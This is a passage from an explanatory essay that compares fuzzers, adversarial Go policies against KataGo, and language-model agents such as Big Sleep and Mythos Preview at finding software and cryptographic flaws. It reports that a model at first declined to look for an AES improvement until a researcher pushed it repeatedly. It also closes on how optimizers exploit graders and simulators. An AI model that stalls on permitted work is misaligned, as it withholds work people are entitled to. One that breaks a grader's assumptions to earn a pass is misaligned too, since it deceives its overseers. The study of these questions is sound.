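Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the other two, they trained KataGo through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all of these defences.

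| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Win rate of a new ring adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 81% result took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended version, and the 42% result took 26%. Another adversary found an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 version. It got that version to give away stones for no benefit and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

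The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more, but they worked best against the exact attacks used in its training. To a human, the later ring attacks look like slight variations on the original, and an expert can easily tell a beginner how to avoid them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself gains little from exploring unusual positions.

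### What fuzzing finds

Software testers have their own narrow searchers. Fuzzing, as Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes it, feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to trigger crashes and bugs. The most widely used fuzzers don't choose these inputs purely at random. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the documentation of one such tool, describes a loop much like an evolutionary algorithm:

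1. Take a stored input and change it slightly.
2. Run the program on the changed input.
3. If the program behaves in a way that no earlier input produced, store the new input as a starting point for further changes.

The fuzzer therefore gets credit for reaching new parts of the program, long before anything crashes. It also keeps the old inputs alongside the new ones, so it can explore features that could not all appear in one file. The search that Such and colleagues used to solve the maze also favoured new places.

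The 2014 demonstration *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* shows how far such feedback can take a search with no knowledge of its target. The fuzzer started with a text file containing only "hello" and fed altered versions of it to a JPEG reader. The reader rejected the original file immediately, but the fuzzer eventually produced valid images. When a program checks a four-byte marker one byte at a time, a fuzzer that can keep each correct byte needs about a thousand random tries on average, compared with about four billion when the program checks all four bytes together.

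Fuzzers struggle with that second kind of check. According to Cipherdyne's *afl-cov*, which measures which parts of a program a fuzzer has reached, code behind a complicated or cryptographic test may be out of reach. Testers often get round this by removing the test from the copy of the program they are fuzzing. The search then succeeds because a person has handled the step that the fuzzer could not.

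### Flaws that language models found after fuzzing

Google Project Zero (2024), Google's security research team, and Google DeepMind reported using a language model agent to search for flaws in SQLite, a widely used database engine that had already been fuzzed for years. The agent, Big Sleep, ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. It found a serious memory flaw, which SQLite's developers fixed the same day, before the code reached an official release.

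The existing fuzzers had missed the flaw because one did not include the affected feature and another tested an older copy of the code. The team then set up a fuzzer that could reach the flaw, but it found nothing in 150 processor-hours. Adding the relevant keywords to its vocabulary did not help. The team concluded that the fuzzer would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing input, because reaching new code was a poor guide in this case.

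The comparison is useful because both methods had the same target, but it does not prove that the model was better overall. The fuzzer was poorly suited to SQLite's text commands, and 150 hours is only about six days on one processor core. The agent also had the advantage of a list of recent changes. Google Project Zero itself thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective at finding flaws.

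Anthropic's later work involved much more heavily tested software. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source projects, some of which had undergone millions of processor-hours of fuzzing. The model had access to fuzzers, but on two of the projects it tried fuzzing and then manual review, and neither worked. It succeeded on one by studying past fixes and looking for places where the developers had not applied them, and on the other by searching for commands that programmers often misuse.

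In a third project, the researchers point out that a fuzzer could run every line and branch of the code and still miss the flaw, because only one specific sequence of operations would expose it. The model found it by understanding how the file format compresses data.

Two months later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a stronger model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed so often that they have written whole papers about how to fuzz it. The FFmpeg flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

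These discoveries took a lot of search as well as knowledge. The team ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The team spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg. An automatic tool detected memory errors, so the model could test its ideas easily and the researchers could discard false alarms.

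Another of their tests compared models of different capability, giving each the same number of attempts. Each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, taken from a large public fuzzing programme. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and took full control of ten programs. Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for this, and attributes the improvement to better coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is good evidence that general capability helps models find flaws, although a more autonomous model may also do more trial and error within a single run.

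### A month of Firefox repairs

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) breaks down the browser's security bugs by how they were found. Mozilla fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them for one release, and people outside Mozilla reported 41. The other 111 were split roughly equally among further Mythos Preview finds, other models, and other techniques such as fuzzing. Fuzzing therefore accounted for at most about 37, or 9% of the total.

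The count measures what each method added in one month, after Mozilla had spent many years fuzzing Firefox and fixing the bugs it found. Most of the bugs that fuzzers find easily were already gone, so the ratio doesn't mean that the model is more than eight times as good as a fuzzer. If the models had been used first, the fuzzers might have found more bugs than the models that month.

The two methods also overlap in practice. Earlier models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms to be useful when Mozilla used them to read code for flaws. Results improved once the models became more capable and could write and run their own tests in a system that Mozilla built on top of its fuzzing equipment. Even then, the model could not use its knowledge to get past every defence, and its logs contained many failed attempts to use a route that Mozilla had already closed by redesigning part of the browser.

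The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. The model's advantage was that it found so many so quickly.

The companies behind these models chose which successes to publicise, so their reports have the same selection bias as the older case reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview produced 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects, but that outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them by late May 2026. They confirmed 90.8% of those as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic's policy was to send the most severe findings for review first.

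### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK was a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. After 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST had kept HAWK in its competition for new standards, according to its announcement *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

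Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Mythos Preview found it with about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation, and with occasional guidance from one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

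The comparison with two years of human review overstates the model's lead. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only a modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition because a secure version would be too inefficient to compete.

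The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) judges that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and comes from applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. This still required broad knowledge, since the model had to read the research and see which ideas might fit together. Nobody reported trying a narrow search program on the same problem, so the HAWK case lets us compare a language model with human experts, but not with a fuzzer or an evolutionary algorithm.

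It was also easy to check. Anthropic released code that, according to The Hacker News (2026), should recover a key for the smallest version in under four hours on a large server. In a second project, the model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard encryption method. That attack was far too slow to run, and two researchers spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct.

The AES project also shows how knowledge can hinder a search. At first, the model would not look for an improvement because it judged that such a heavily studied method had nothing left to find. The researcher had to tell it repeatedly to keep trying, whereas a fuzzer runs on its target without first assessing whether there is anything to find.

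### When knowledge replaces feedback

These cases suggest that narrow search does well when trials take few resources and partial progress raises the score. General reasoning seems to help most when the steps toward a flaw earn no partial credit, as in the earlier analysis of multi-step exploits.

KataGo fits the first half of the pattern, but the researchers had to create much of the partial credit by arranging its opponents from weak to strong. Fuzzers get partial credit for each new part of a program they reach. Google's follow-up on SQLite comes closest to testing the whole pattern, because a fuzzer and a language model looked for the same flaw, and reaching new code gave the fuzzer little guidance towards it. The model found the flaw by reading the code and running tests, but the fuzzer found nothing.

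Even so, the model did not reason directly to the answer. The team describes the model's first idea as vague, and the test it wrote exposed a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. The model explained the flaw clearly only after the program crashed. Some of what looks like general reasoning is therefore trial and error, but with much better guesses.

A fairer test would take many known flaws, sort them by how much partial credit a searcher receives on the way to each, and let a fuzzer and a language model search for all of them on equal budgets. If the pattern is right, the fuzzer's success should fall steeply as the partial credit disappears, and the model's should fall more slowly. If the model leads by the same margin throughout, general capability helps everywhere and the type of feedback matters less than these cases suggest.

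The pattern seen with software flaws may not fully apply to flawed objectives. Simulators, test suites and graders are all software, so being good at finding bugs helps an optimizer find exploits. But most bugs don't raise a score. If a racing simulator crashed, the run would usually end and earn nothing, so an optimizer trained on the score would learn to avoid crashing it. An exploit has to break the designers' assumptions while leaving the scoring intact, so a fuzzer could find many inputs that crash a grader without finding any that earn a pass.
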